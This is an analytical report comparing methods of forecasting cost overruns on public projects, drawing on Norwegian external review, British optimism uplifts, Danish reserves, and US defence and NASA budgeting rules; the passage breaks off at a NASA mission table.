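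The evidence that teams spend contingency because it exists is weaker. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that "if the money is there, it's going to be spent", but that was an expert's opinion. The best measurement is the Network Rail study, whose records can't show whether teams spent the whole allowance or cut work to fit it.

Flyvbjerg also described how too little contingency can harm a project. When the money runs out, managers have to deal with the press and look for more funding instead of running the work, and delivery gets worse. If he is right on both points, a generous allowance raises costs on some projects and lowers them on others. There is no reliable estimate of the size of either effect.

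Sponsors have a clear incentive to lower their first estimate when they know an uplift is coming, but there is little evidence that they do. The tie case isn't an example, because tie challenged the uplift and not the base estimate. If many sponsors were cutting their base estimates, measured overruns should grow after uplifts become compulsory. The typical rail overrun instead fell between the 2004 and 2020 datasets, but they contain different projects, so this is only slight evidence that British sponsors haven't been doing it.

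Defenders of uplifts have remedies for some of this. One is to restrict access to contingency funds, as Denmark does with its central reserve and, according to Flyvbjerg, the UK government does for its major projects. Another is to release the allowance by formula. The 2004 guidance suggests shrinking the uplift in proportion to spending, so a project with a 57 percent uplift that has spent 30 percent of its budget would keep an uplift of 40 percent. The rule is crude, since a project can spend a lot before it meets its worst problems, but it stops managers from releasing the allowance faster because they feel confident.

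Flyvbjerg thought the most efficient remedy was a contract under which client and contractor share both savings and overspending, so that the contractor gains nothing by using up the reserve. He told the inquiry that fixed-price contracts almost never stay fixed, because something unforeseen happens and the two sides argue over who should pay. Hardie agreed, and thought public bodies were short-sighted to resist sharing savings. tie's pursuit of a "fixed price" had helped it win approval for the tram, although the tram contract left tie paying for much of what could go wrong.

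## What happens when both methods are tried on the same projects?

Researchers can compare the two methods directly by applying each to the surviving original estimates of finished projects and seeing which comes closer to the actual outcomes. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed the published comparisons. On the whole, the results favour the class record, meaning the distribution of overruns in similar past projects. But nobody has pooled the results in a meta-analysis, and the researchers measured error in different ways. Most of the studies compare the class record with a simulation, a formula or the uncorrected estimate, and hardly any compare it with the judgement of an experienced reviewer who examines each project.

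### Against simulations and progress reports

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared forecasts based on the record of similar past projects with forecasts from two methods that use details of the project itself. These were Monte Carlo simulation, as used in quantitative risk assessments, and earned value management, which forecasts the final cost from progress so far. Suppose a road has a budget of £100 million, and the work finished to date should have cost £20 million but cost £25 million. If the remaining work overruns at the same rate, the road will cost £125 million.

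Cantarelli and colleagues report that the class record gave the best forecasts of both cost and time. It did best on accuracy, stability (how little a forecast moves during the project) and timeliness (how good the forecasts are at different stages). Its stability means little, because it produces one forecast before work starts and never changes it. Its better timeliness is more surprising, since earned value can use actual spending as the project goes on. But there is little spending to use early in a project, and a ministry deciding whether to build has none, so it can't use earned value at all.

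Cantarelli and colleagues describe this as a test on one construction project. Two equally good methods would each have an even chance of coming closer on a single project, so the win is weak evidence. The researchers also tried four reference classes, from all construction projects down to office finishing works. Forecasts based on the class record were more accurate than the other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

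*Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2017), a follow-up using 23 real projects, changes the earned value formula so that a single parameter controls how strongly the forecast reacts to recent performance. This method forecast time and cost more accurately than the best existing methods, and adding the record of the reference class improved it further. Cantarelli and colleagues list the study as a win for reference class forecasting over its rivals, but the paper reports that the combination was the most accurate.

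Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, estimate that the smoothing method could improve on the best earned value methods by 14.8 percent for time and 25.1 percent for cost if its parameter is chosen well. Batselier's 2016 thesis, *Empirical evaluation of existing and novel approaches for project forecasting and control*, had already found that ordinary earned value forecasts could be highly accurate once a project was under way.

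### 420 Turkish buildings

The largest tests come from Turkey, where Bayram and Al-Jibouri collected the estimates and final costs of 420 public buildings. In *Efficacy of Estimation Methods in Forecasting Building Projects' Costs* (2016), they fitted their corrections to 316 of the projects and tested them on the other 104. They started from three kinds of estimate: a standard cost per square metre multiplied by the floor area, the client's detailed estimate, and the contract price. They tried five ways of predicting the final cost, including the class record, regression and two kinds of neural network.

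Cantarelli and colleagues scored the forecasts on the average miss in money and in percent, the root-mean-square error (which counts large misses more heavily) and an overall index. They found that the best method depended on the starting estimate, but that the class record and regression generally did best. The class record did best before design, when the only estimate was the cost per square metre, and simple regression and one of the neural networks did best after design.

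Regression, like an uplift, is fitted to finished buildings, so its advantage once there is a design to examine is not necessarily a win for case evidence. An uplift multiplies every estimate by the same number, whereas a regression can give small and large projects different percentages. If the fitted rule is £50,000 plus 1.05 times the estimate, for example, a £500,000 building goes up by 15 percent and a £5 million building by 6 percent. The Turkish results therefore support a more flexible formula at the later stage. They provide no evidence about reviewers, because none took part.

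In a companion paper, *Application of Reference Class Forecasting in Turkish Public Construction Projects* (2016), Bayram and Al-Jibouri used the reference class's record to correct contract prices. They found that prices needed an uplift of 4 percent for an even chance of overrun and 44 percent for a 10 percent chance. They again held back a quarter of the projects to test the uplifts, the kind of check De Reyck and colleagues wanted for the British ones. They report that 65 percent of the test projects needed only the 4 percent uplift. If that means 65 percent finished within it, the uplift was too high, since only about half should have done so, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap.

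If the logarithm of final cost over contract price follows a bell curve, the two uplifts imply that its spread is about 0.25. That is close to the 0.28 for the 977 roads in the British ministry's international data. So even after the contract is signed, overruns on buildings in one country differ enough for an unbiased and fairly precise reviewer to forecast them more accurately than a single percentage uplift does.

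A later study, *Cost forecasting using RCF* (2018), compared two traditional methods on 369 Turkish public buildings, one based on cost per square metre and the other on a detailed build-up of unit prices. Cantarelli and colleagues report that the detailed estimates were no better than the crude ones. Correcting the crude estimates using the record of similar projects improved them considerably. Both methods produced overestimates as well as underestimates, so some of the corrections were reductions.

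Bayram and Al-Jibouri tested these corrections on a random 14 percent of the projects. This is a sound way to check a formula, but it puts old and new buildings in both the test group and the rest, so it hardly detects changes over time. A ministry has to predict next year's projects from ones that finished years ago.

### Where the class record lost or added nothing

The clearest result in favour of a case method comes from Australian roads. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, studied a state road authority that combined the record of similar past projects with a conventional fixed contingency. Cantarelli and colleagues report that this blend was more accurate than fixed contingency alone. But risk-based estimating, in which the team prices the project's own risks, had a smaller average error than the blend, and its errors varied less.

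The authority had used risk-based estimating on only a few projects, and the two samples contained very different kinds of road. If those few projects were mostly simple, they would have come in closer to their estimates under any method. Cantarelli and colleagues found no other study that directly compared risk-based estimating with reference class forecasting, so this small and uneven sample is almost all the evidence on how the two compare. Park's comparison of British and American budgets has the same weakness, since it also used different projects for each method.

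Allahaim, Liu and Kong reached a similar result in Saudi Arabia in 2016. They surveyed managers of infrastructure projects and built a model that sets contingency from a project's risks. Overruns were smaller on average and varied less with this model than with contingency set from the class record at P50 or P90, or by a blend of methods. Only the P50 comparison is fair on average overrun, because a P90 budget is deliberately generous.

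Fridgeirsson's finding that Iceland's road agency had no urgent need for the method is also weaker support for case-by-case work than it seems. The agency was already learning from the past, because its existing method relied on time series data.

Lordan-Perret and colleagues (2023) applied the class record to decommissioning costs from nine American nuclear plants. Traditional methods could do better at moderate confidence levels, while the class record tended to do better at higher levels of risk exposure. Cantarelli and colleagues list the study's results as mixed, though elsewhere they say it proved the class-record method effective.

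Nine plants are a small sample for setting a cautious budget. Lordan-Perret and colleagues used a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks to measure how reliable such a sample is. In its simplest form, the formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.8ⁿ that the largest of n past overruns is at least as big as the true P80. With nine plants, that chance is 87 percent. For P95 it is 1 − 0.95⁹, or only 37 percent, and an analyst would need 59 plants to be 95 percent sure that the largest overrun was at least as big as the true P95.

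Small firms have a shortage of similar projects. Walczak and Majchrzak tried reference class forecasting at one chemical company in 2018 and found that it suited large, uniform groups of projects. Most companies have a few projects of many different kinds.

### How similar should the past projects be?

Every test above depends on which past projects the researchers counted as similar. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam varied that choice. They interviewed 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy about which properties make two projects alike, and picked the six best. They then built reference classes from 52 real projects, matching on one property, then two, up to all six. The table, from their conference paper *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, shows the average improvement over the original forecasts in percentage points.

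| Matching properties | Time forecasts | Cost forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3.56 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 6.89 | 3.82 |
| 6 | 6.56 | 3.15 |

Matching on more properties improved forecasts up to the fifth property, but adding a sixth made them slightly worse. That drop is too small to establish that five is the right number. Even the best classes improved cost forecasts by less than 4 points.

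The researchers tried a second version of the uplift that also allowed for variation within each class. On average, its forecasts were worse than uncorrected ones by about 4 points for cost and 6 for time. The researchers suspected that it overcorrected. Any cautious budget will look bad when scored as a best guess, so this result doesn't show that funders should ignore variation when they decide how much money to hold.

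Matching projects on many properties quickly leaves few in each class. If each of five properties had only two possible values, 52 projects would be spread over 32 possible classes, fewer than two per class on average. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021), in *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, therefore conclude that narrower classes are more accurate but less reliable. They used cross-validation, forecasting each project, or group of projects, from the others.

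A few closely matched projects can give a good central forecast but a poor P80. With no drift, the earlier formula gives a blanket correction a squared error of t²(1 + 1/n), where t is the spread of overruns in the class and n is the number of past projects. If all 52 projects have a spread of 0.30 and a narrower class has a spread of 0.25, the typical error is 0.30 with the full set, 0.27 with five similar projects and 0.31 with only two. The P80 from five projects is unreliable because there is a one in three chance that all five overruns are below the true P80 (0.8⁵ = 0.33). A ministry could take the central figure from a narrow class and the upper end of the curve from a broad one.

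Project type may also be the wrong basis for matching. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan proposed in 2024 comparing a planned one with projects of similar novelty and complexity. Graham Winch has likewise argued for measuring how unique a megaproject is before relying on comparisons. Both ideas seem sensible, but they replace a label that anyone can check, such as "railway", with a judgement that a promoter can dispute. Cantarelli and colleagues ask how much the forecast would vary if different managers chose the reference class for the same project. Testing this would take few resources, and they list it as future work.

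### Mixtures of the two

Combining the two methods has given the best results in the literature, but the evidence for it is among the weakest. Bordley (2014) started with the class record and updated it with a forecast from a model of the project. The combination had lower error and variance than either source alone, as expected from the combination formula. But he used simulated decisions, which can't show whether real reviewers' errors are unrelated to those of the class record.

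Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer's similarity weighting produced better forecasts than regression models in their 2012 experiments. The method is a low-effort compromise when there are too few data to split into narrow classes, because less similar projects still count, but with less weight. Zani, Adey and Carroll later based the weights on data instead of judgement. They tested this in a simulated application to figures from earlier studies and found an improvement over the unweighted class record.

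Natarajan (2022) used records of offshore oil and gas projects and a survey of 26 professionals. Forecasts based on the class record were more accurate than conventional ones, and a machine-learning model trained on the same data was significantly more accurate still. The model builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by those before it, and can learn, for example, that a certain type of platform overruns more in deep water. The model's advantage may not carry over to other fields, since the recorded features of Network Rail's projects explained very little of the variation in their overruns.

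Zangeneh and McCabe (2022) ran three rounds of interviews and surveys with experts on industrial megaprojects, and used the answers to adjust the class record for risks in a project's organisation and technology. The adjusted record did better than the class record alone. Of these studies, theirs is the closest to having a reviewer adjust an uplift.

Oxford Global Projects also recommended combining methods in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*. The recommendation carries some weight because the consultancy supplies reference class data. Its review of the research concluded that reference class forecasts do better than other methods only if the past projects are similar, there are enough of them and the new project is large. It also observed that traditional methods often get the P50 right but leave some projects with very large overruns. The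 nuclear results fit that pattern, with traditional methods stronger in the middle of the range and the reference class stronger towards the upper end. Nine power plants and a consultancy's impression can't show that the pattern is general, but if it is, a team's own estimate should count for more in the central forecast and the reference class for more in the reserve.

### Judgement with remembered cases

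Some projects have no usable class record, only a few cases that people remember. Litsiou and colleagues tested whether recalling such cases improves forecasts. They gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission and asked how many of its scientific objectives it would achieve, in five bands from 0–20 percent to 81–100 percent. The students first answered unaided. Two days later they recalled similar projects, rated how similar they were and answered again. Finally, groups of six or seven met and agreed on an answer.

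| Method | Time allowed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 5 minutes | 22.64% |
| Recalled analogies | 15 minutes | 27.27% |
| Groups sharing analogies | about 2 hours | 57.14% |

Random guessing among five bands would be right 20 percent of the time, so unaided judgement was only slightly better than chance here. Recalling analogies helped little. The percentages match 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the improvement may come entirely from students missing the second session.

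The groups' 57 percent matches four groups out of seven, a tiny sample. The groups also had far more time than the individuals, had already considered the question twice and had laptops with internet access, which could have helped them identify the mission. The experiment can't separate the effect of analogies from that of time, discussion or a search engine. Litsiou and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Green, in which analogies reduced forecast errors by an average of 40 percent across ten comparisons, but those comparisons came from only three studies.

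### What tests on finished projects leave out

Several favourable studies began with a single large project. Steininger, Groth and Weber found that using the record of similar projects greatly improved the forecast for Stuttgart 21, a German railway project. Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied Australian roads) used a class of 30 long Chinese bridges to bring the estimate for the Hangzhou Bay Bridge closer to its final cost. These studies fairly demonstrate how the method works, but almost any increase improves the forecast for a project that overran badly. If a £100 million estimate turns into a £160 million bill, doubling the estimate leaves an error of £40 million, compared with £60 million if it is left alone. A test of the method therefore also needs to include projects that stayed within budget.

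Some measures also improve automatically when budgets are larger. Koch and Søndergaard reported that offshore wind farms would be much more likely to finish within budget if the budget were larger. That is true of any project, so it isn't evidence of accurate forecasting. An error measure calculated on completed projects leaves out the losses from rejecting good ones, which was the problem in the World Bank dam study.

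People who invent a forecasting method often test it themselves, choosing the data, the rival methods and the settings. Cantarelli and colleagues therefore call for benchmark studies that run every version on the same projects with the same error measures. Recent work hasn't filled this gap. *Revisiting Cost Forecasting Methods in Construction Projects* (Muhammad, Tariq and Eross, 2026) classifies the methods and offers a framework for choosing between them, but it is a conceptual review and doesn't test their accuracy.

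A benchmark on old projects would still not show how estimators respond to an uplift. The Turkish officials who priced those 420 buildings didn't know that anyone would later apply one. Officials who expect an uplift can lower their base estimates, and updates to the class record may not keep up with those reductions.

Suppose roads cost £125 million and sponsors want the ministry to forecast £100 million. At first they submit £100 million, so the measured overrun is 25 percent, and the ministry adopts that as its uplift. Sponsors then submit £80 million, which the uplift raises to £100 million. The roads still cost £125 million, so the measured overrun is now 56 percent. The ministry raises the uplift to match, sponsors submit £64 million, and the overrun grows to 95 percent. The corrected forecast stays at £100 million throughout, even though a backtest would show each uplift perfectly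 fitting the finished roads it was calculated from.

This is an extreme case, because engineers and auditors would object to a £64 million estimate long before the end. Cantarelli and colleagues suggest measuring such behaviour first in classroom experiments, and having a separate team apply the uplift. A field test would be slower but more convincing. A government would record the uplifted forecast and an independent reviewer's forecast when each project came up for approval, including those it went on to reject, and compare both with the outcomes of the projects it built. The test would need outside reviewers for a long run of large projects and would take a decade or more.

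## How well has Norway's outside review of every large project worked?

Norway has hired outside reviewers for its large state projects since 2000, so its record is the closest substitute for the missing test of experienced reviewers. Most reviewed projects have finished within the budgets parliament approved, but many had already become much more expensive before reviewers checked those budgets.

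The scheme followed a series of expensive failures in the 1980s and 1990s. Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015), in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, report that a government working group found overruns in eight of the 11 large projects it examined. The finance ministry then made outside review of cost estimates compulsory, and in 2005 it added a review of what to build, at an earlier stage of planning.

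### How the reviews work

Under the finance ministry's current rules (Finansdepartementet, *Statens prosjektmodell*, 2025), a project must enter the scheme if its expected budget ceiling is above NOK 1 billion (very roughly £75 million), or NOK 300 million for a digital project. The scheme excludes state oil investments and the electricity grid company, and regional hospital trusts follow their own rules. Two state companies that build railways and major roads, Bane NOR and Nye Veier, arrange their own checks of final budgets.

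The concept review comes before the cabinet chooses a solution. The responsible ministry has to compare doing nothing with at least two fundamentally different options, such as a bridge and a better ferry, and consultants check its analysis. The budget review comes after detailed planning and before parliament votes on the money. Consultants who have already worked on a project can't review it.

For the budget review, the agency supplies a management plan, a complete base estimate and at least two possible contract strategies. The consultants check these and then make their own probabilistic estimate, much like a quantitative risk assessment. Their estimate is still largely an inside view, even though they work outside the project.

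The agency's target is normally the P50. Parliament's ceiling is normally the P85 minus the value of a "cut list" of things the project could drop if money ran short. If the P50 is NOK 2.0 billion, the P85 is NOK 2.3 billion and the possible cuts are worth NOK 0.1 billion, the agency has to aim for NOK 2.0 billion and parliament approves up to NOK 2.2 billion. The agency needs its ministry's consent to go above the target, which makes it harder for managers to spend the reserve just because it is available.

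### What the finished projects cost

The newest figures come from the Concept research programme at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The finance ministry funds the programme, which assesses the ministry's own scheme. Volden (2025), in *Nytt fra Concept-programmet*, reports that 111 finished projects cost on average 5 percent less than parliament's ceiling. Of these projects, 27 percent exceeded the ceiling and 58 percent exceeded the agency's target.

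The targets were fairly accurate. About half of all projects should exceed a true P50, and *State of Norwegian Projects* (Klakegg, 2025) found an average overrun of only 4.4 percent against the P50 targets in a slightly older set of 94 projects.

The ceilings were too low for the risk they were meant to cover. If they had been true P85s, about 17 of the 111 projects (15 percent) would have exceeded them, but about 30 did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. Klakegg's averages also imply that the ceiling was typically only about 10 percent above the target. The Norwegian estimators underestimated the risk, as did the American teams whose P70 budgets were enough only 53 percent of the time.

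Volden says the cost results are getting worse. Delays are a bigger problem than cost overruns. Projects finished ten months late on average, although the median delay was two months. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) found that only about a third of the 111 projects met both their cost and time targets. It also reported trouble in some large projects still under construction, whose costs are not yet in the averages.

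### Roads before and after the reviews

*Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) found that about 25 percent of 96 reviewed projects went over budget, and concluded that better estimating and outside review can greatly reduce overruns. But a low overrun rate doesn't show what caused it. Odeck and colleagues tested the effect of the reviews more directly by comparing large roads estimated from 1993 to 1999 with those estimated after the reviews began.

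| Outturn compared with the budget ceiling | Before reviews | After reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 18 | 22 |
| Average deviation | +13% | −11% |
| Share over the ceiling | 72% | 27% |
| Standard deviation | 22 points | 17 points |
| Largest overrun | 71% | 20% |

Overruns clearly fell, but some of the fall may come from a change in what the ceiling meant. Klakegg says the road administration adopted probabilistic estimates only in the mid-1990s, so some of the older budgets can't have been true P85s. If they were closer to P50s, moving to ceilings about 10 percent higher would explain perhaps 10 of the 24 points.

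A fixed percentage would also have had almost the same effect as the reviews. Raising all 18 of the older ceilings by 27 percent would have changed the average deviation from 13 percent over to 11 percent under, and the standard deviation from 22 points to 17. The reviews seem to have raised budgets without making it easier to tell which roads would overrun, though that is supposed to be the main advantage of case-by-case work. With so few roads, and with the later ones much larger, a modest gain could have gone unnoticed.

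The timing suggests that the reviews had some effect. Roads costing less than NOK 50 million, which were never reviewed, overran by about 11 percent both before and after 2000. Roads costing more than NOK 100 million went from 9 percent over to 4 percent under. Many of these were also too small for review, and Odeck and colleagues think the scheme improved estimates for them too. But a general improvement in how the administration estimated larger roads would produce the same pattern.

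Odeck and colleagues also compared the agency's estimates with the consultants' estimates for the same roads. Final costs averaged 11 percent below the agency's figures and 3 percent below the consultants', so they concluded that the consultants were more accurate and that the agency seemed to inflate its figures. The difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.07). More importantly, a ceiling is supposed to be higher than the likely cost, so the consultants' figures would have made worse ceilings even though they were closer to the average cost. If the consultants' errors varied as much as the agency's, about 40 percent of the roads would have exceeded the consultants' ceilings, compared with 27 percent for the agency's.

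Reviewers are sometimes more cautious than agencies. *External quality assurance of defence investment projects*, a study by Norway's defence research institute (FFI) of reviews from 2019 to 2025, found that reviewers consistently judged uncertainty to be higher than the project teams did.

### Cost growth before the budget review

A project can finish on budget and still cost far more than anyone expected when the government chose it. *Kostnadskontroll i prosjekters tidligfase* (Welde, Aass and Haaskjold, 2025) summarises an earlier study by Welde that compared the final costs of Norwegian roads with three different baselines.

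| Starting estimate | Roads | Average growth to final cost |
|---|---|---|
| First mention of the project in parliament | 15 | 53% |
| Priority in the national transport plan | 21 | 38% |
| Approved agency target | 31 | 1% |

The rows cover different numbers of roads, but the pattern is strong. Welde, Odeck and Saxebol (2015) likewise put the average increase in cost estimates during early planning at 30 to 50 percent and the overrun during construction at close to zero. NTNU slides on 38 road and rail projects show an average increase of 49 percent from one national transport plan to the next. The most extreme increases were in a set of 12 projects that Welde and colleagues describe, where estimates rose by 70 to 1,300 percent between the first estimate and the formal decision.

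Welde (2017) warns in *Cost escalations in the front-end of projects* that low early cost estimates can lead a government to choose the wrong project. Suppose the cabinet chooses a tunnel estimated at NOK 2.0 billion over a bridge estimated at NOK 2.4 billion. By the budget review, the tunnel's estimate has risen to NOK 3.0 billion, and it is built for that amount. The project counts as a success in the outturn data, but the bridge might have cost only NOK 2.6 billion.

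The concept review was supposed to help prevent this, but at first it didn't do so reliably. Welde and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Jordal of 27 projects that had been through both reviews. The projects' estimates rose by an average of 43 percent after inflation between the first review and the second.

In 2017 the government tightened the rules. It now sets a P50 cost target before or early in detailed planning, and the project must log every later change. Farid found that estimates for 12 later projects fell by 3 percent between the two reviews, although several of the projects had become smaller. In a later study of 20 projects, Welde and colleagues found that estimates at the end of detailed planning averaged only 3 percent above the new target.

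This is promising, but the target is often set some time after the concept choice. For roads, it is set only after the local land-use plan, so any cost growth before then isn't counted. Judging by the change logs, costs seem to have risen mainly because planners worked out the details, and fallen mainly because managers made deliberate cuts. New outside requirements accounted for very little. Welde and colleagues didn't measure whether the cuts also removed useful parts of projects.

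Sweden had a similar pattern without Norway's scheme. *Cost overruns in Swedish infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2023) found that cost estimates rose considerably during planning, but estimates made at the start of construction showed no systematic error. So at least some of the accuracy of Norway's final budgets probably comes from their being set late rather than from the outside review.

### What reviewers add and what they cost

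Unlike a blanket uplift, outside review also includes advice on how to run the project. NTNU's *Dagens ordning* lists an analysis of likely pitfalls among the reviewers' tasks. Concreto's *KS2 NTNU campussamling*, a budget review of a university campus, recommended strengthening the client's organisation and dividing the target between sub-projects, with a central reserve for the project director. FFI found that defence reviewers often criticised vague goals, missing cost-benefit analysis and weak contract strategies. This advice may prevent some overruns, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the new cost estimate.

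Reviews can also help stop poor projects. *Statlige KS-prosjekter som har stoppet opp* (Jordal, Samset and Whist, 2018) lists projects that the government rejected, put on hold or sent back for more study. It also mentions a joke that the scheme's main benefit is stopping the worst proposals. The list can't show how many of these projects would have gone ahead without a review.

The reviews take time as well as consultants' fees. The finance ministry commissioned EY's *Kartlegging av tid og kostnader ved KS-ordningen* (2016) to map both for 23 reviewed projects. If the reviews delayed a project with net benefits of NOK 500 million by a year, it would lose about NOK 19 million in value at a discount rate of 4 percent a year. The delay is probably shorter than the reviews, because some planning can continue while they run. Some officials told Welde and colleagues that the newer cost targets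 had lengthened decision-making and could draw attention away from benefits.

### Norway, Denmark and the UK

Denmark, by comparison, has used fixed reserves for roads and railways, adding 50 percent at the concept stage and 30 percent at the budget stage. In draft results from *PROGRAM DENMARK* (Svejvig 2025), none of ten Danish roads under this system overran, and they averaged 42 percent below budget. Twelve Danish railways averaged 24 percent below. The report also covers nine Norwegian roads and nine Norwegian railways, and both groups averaged about 5 percent below.

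If the Danish budgets included the 30 percent reserve, the railways cost almost exactly their base estimates and the roads cost a quarter less than theirs. The fixed reserves prevented overruns but tied up a lot of money the projects didn't need. Norway's case-by-case budgets were much closer to the final cost, though the data are early and the samples are small.

The six large IT projects under Denmark's newer IT rules overran by 80 percent on average, compared with 2 percent for 13 in Norway. One Danish project overran by 402 percent, which accounts for most of the Danish average. Fixed percentages can't explain the gap, because Denmark also estimates risk separately for each IT project and has a council review it.

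Of the five tests of a better forecast, only the first three have usable numbers for comparing Norway with the UK. The British figures come from Park's 39 transport projects.

| Test | Norway | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Average overrun against P50 | 4% (94 projects) | 5% |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 17 points (22 roads, against the ceiling) | 40 points, or about 29 without one extreme project |
| Calibration | 42% within P50, 73% within P85 | 62% within P50 |

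Norway's smaller spread is weak evidence for case-by-case review, because it covers only roads, and the costs of Norway's roads varied just as much, relative to their average, before the reviews began.

The fourth test is whether the system leads to better choices of project. Norway requires planners to consider real alternatives, while a British uplift can't change how projects rank within a class. But Volden reports that the average profitability of Norwegian roads has fallen, especially since 2000, mainly because time savings have shrunk and construction costs have risen. Later evaluations of reviewed projects also found that many could have met their goals more cheaply.

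The UK's approach has an advantage at the early stage, when Norway's estimates used to be worst. The UK adds 46 percent to road cost estimates at the strategic stage, which is close to the 38 to 53 percent by which the costs of Norwegian roads exceeded their early estimates. Adding 46 percent to a Norwegian estimate from before 2017 would have removed most of the average error, but doing so now might make forecasts much too high if the fall in early cost growth that Farid found has lasted.

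The two systems also create different opportunities for manipulation. A British promoter can offset an uplift by lowering the base estimate. A Norwegian agency can't control the consultants' figure, but it can ask for a high budget ceiling, and has reason to, because it is judged on staying within budget. It can also use a low early estimate to win support for a project before the reviews.

The Norwegian and British results don't show clearly which approach works better. Norway's data include defence equipment, buildings and IT, while 35 of Park's 39 British projects are roads. Both countries' figures are measured from budgets set late in planning and leave out cancelled or unfinished projects. The British budgets are also a poor test of uplifts, because the transport ministry bases them on each project's own risk assessment. Comparing the two countries' final costs therefore mostly compares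 two case-by-case methods.

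## Which corrections has defence procurement tried, and did they reduce cost growth?

Defence ministries have tried risk reserves, uniform confidence levels, across-the-board adjustments and independent estimates. The American system has the longest record, and most of its reforms left average cost growth about the same. The best evidence of improvement is for a 1969 reform. Since then, cost growth seems to have depended more on the state of the defence budget when a programme was approved than on the rules in force.

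### How far do weapons overrun?

American studies usually measure cost growth from Milestone B, the decision to start full development, when the design is still unfinished. *Historical Cost Growth of Completed Weapon System Programs*, a 2006 study by RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military, found a "systematic bias toward underestimating costs". Programmes completed over the previous 30 years cost on average 46 percent more than their Milestone B estimates, according to a RAND summary republished by DefenceTalk.

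An earlier RAND study, *An Analysis of Weapon System Cost Growth* (Drezner, Jarvaise and colleagues, 1993), had found average cost growth of only 20 percent across 197 programmes. Part of the gap probably comes from unfinished programmes, which lower an average because their costs are still rising. *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?* (Younossi, Arena and colleagues, 2007) examined both completed and ongoing programmes and found that growth in development costs had stayed high for three decades without significant improvement.

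Some of this growth comes from buying fewer units, not from forecasting error. The Air Force expected to buy 132 B-2 bombers and ended up with 21, which spread the development bill over far fewer aircraft. If a bomber cost $20 billion to develop and $500 million per aircraft to build, the average cost would be $652 million for 132 aircraft and $1,452 million for 21. The unit cost would more than double even if the estimators had priced everything correctly.

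Recent figures show the same pattern. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, compared cost estimates for the Pentagon's largest programmes with those from a year earlier. Of 72 programmes with cost data, 46 had become more expensive, by $122 billion in total, and 16 had become cheaper, by $47 billion. GAO puts the rise at $51.8 billion for the programmes it had also covered the year before. That is a little over 2 percent, and if it continued for 12 years, costs would grow by about 30 percent. But some of the increase came from ordering more equipment, including aircraft carriers.

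Schedule forecasts look no better. The 43 programmes that have delivered a first usable capability took 11 years on average. The 17 that haven't yet, but have a date, are expected to take more than 12. Another six needed new dates but hadn't set them. GAO also found eight programmes that had postponed tests or production decisions without officially moving their delivery dates by a similar amount, so it expects more delays.

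### One confidence level for every programme

The Pentagon has rarely added a fixed percentage to estimates, as Britain does. Its closest equivalent is a rule that programmes should budget for the same chance of staying within budget, such as 50% (P50) or 80% (P80). Each team still uses its own risk analysis to set the amount, so the budget can be too low, as tie's P90 allowance was in Edinburgh.

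In the 1970s the US Army tried correcting cost estimates programme by programme with the Total Risk Assessing Cost Estimate, or TRACE. John M. Cockerham & Associates wrote the *US Army Total Risk Assessing Cost Estimate (TRACE) Guidelines* (1976) for the Army's missile command. Analysts modelled a development programme as a sequence of tasks, including failed tests and redesigns, and simulated it many times. The TRACE was the median simulated cost (P50). If the base estimate was $100 million and the TRACE $118 million, the programme manager received $100 million and Army headquarters held the other $18 million until the manager could show a need for it.

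The Army later extended TRACE from development to production. There seems to be no published test of whether TRACE programmes finished closer to their forecasts than others. Drezner and colleagues found no significant change in average cost growth between 1960 and 1990, a period that includes the years when the Army was using TRACE. Their sample included programmes from all the services, so they could easily have missed a modest effect in the Army's.

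Congress set a more demanding standard in the Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009. Officials had to disclose the confidence level behind each major programme's estimate and justify any level below 80 percent. Within two years, Congress dropped the 80 percent figure and asked instead for a "high degree of confidence" that a programme would not need significant extra money. It later required only a general discussion of risk.

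Funding every programme at P80 would have been expensive. Suppose the Pentagon has 20 programmes, each with a median cost of $1 billion and a spread of 0.30 in the logarithm of cost. Each needs $1.29 billion to reach P80, or about $25.7 billion in total. If their costs vary independently, overruns on some programmes will be partly offset by underruns on others, and a shared budget of about $22.1 billion would have an 80 percent chance of covering all 20. That is $3.6 billion less, enough for three more programmes. The saving is smaller if something like inflation or a shortage of engineers raises all the costs together.

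### NASA's 70 percent rule

NASA, the US space agency, has a similar rule, and its results have been published. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the agency adopted the Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level in 2009, after three years of introducing more sophisticated probabilistic estimates. A NASA directive requires officials to plan and budget projects at 70 percent confidence, or at another level that the responsible official approves, and to justify anything lower.

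"Joint" means that the project has a 70 percent chance of meeting both its budget and its launch date. If cost and schedule were unrelated, the project would need about an 84 percent chance of meeting each, since 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.70. In practice they are closely related, because a delayed project has to keep paying its engineers.

*The Efficacy of NASA's Joint Confidence Level Policy* (Prince, 2019) compared successive estimates for NASA missions with their final costs. On average, the final cost was 23.9 percent above the earlier estimate but 2.7 percent below the later one. The later estimate is presumably the budget NASA committed to under the policy. The table gives figures for eight of the missions, in millions of dollars.

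| Mission | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Final cost | Final against later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
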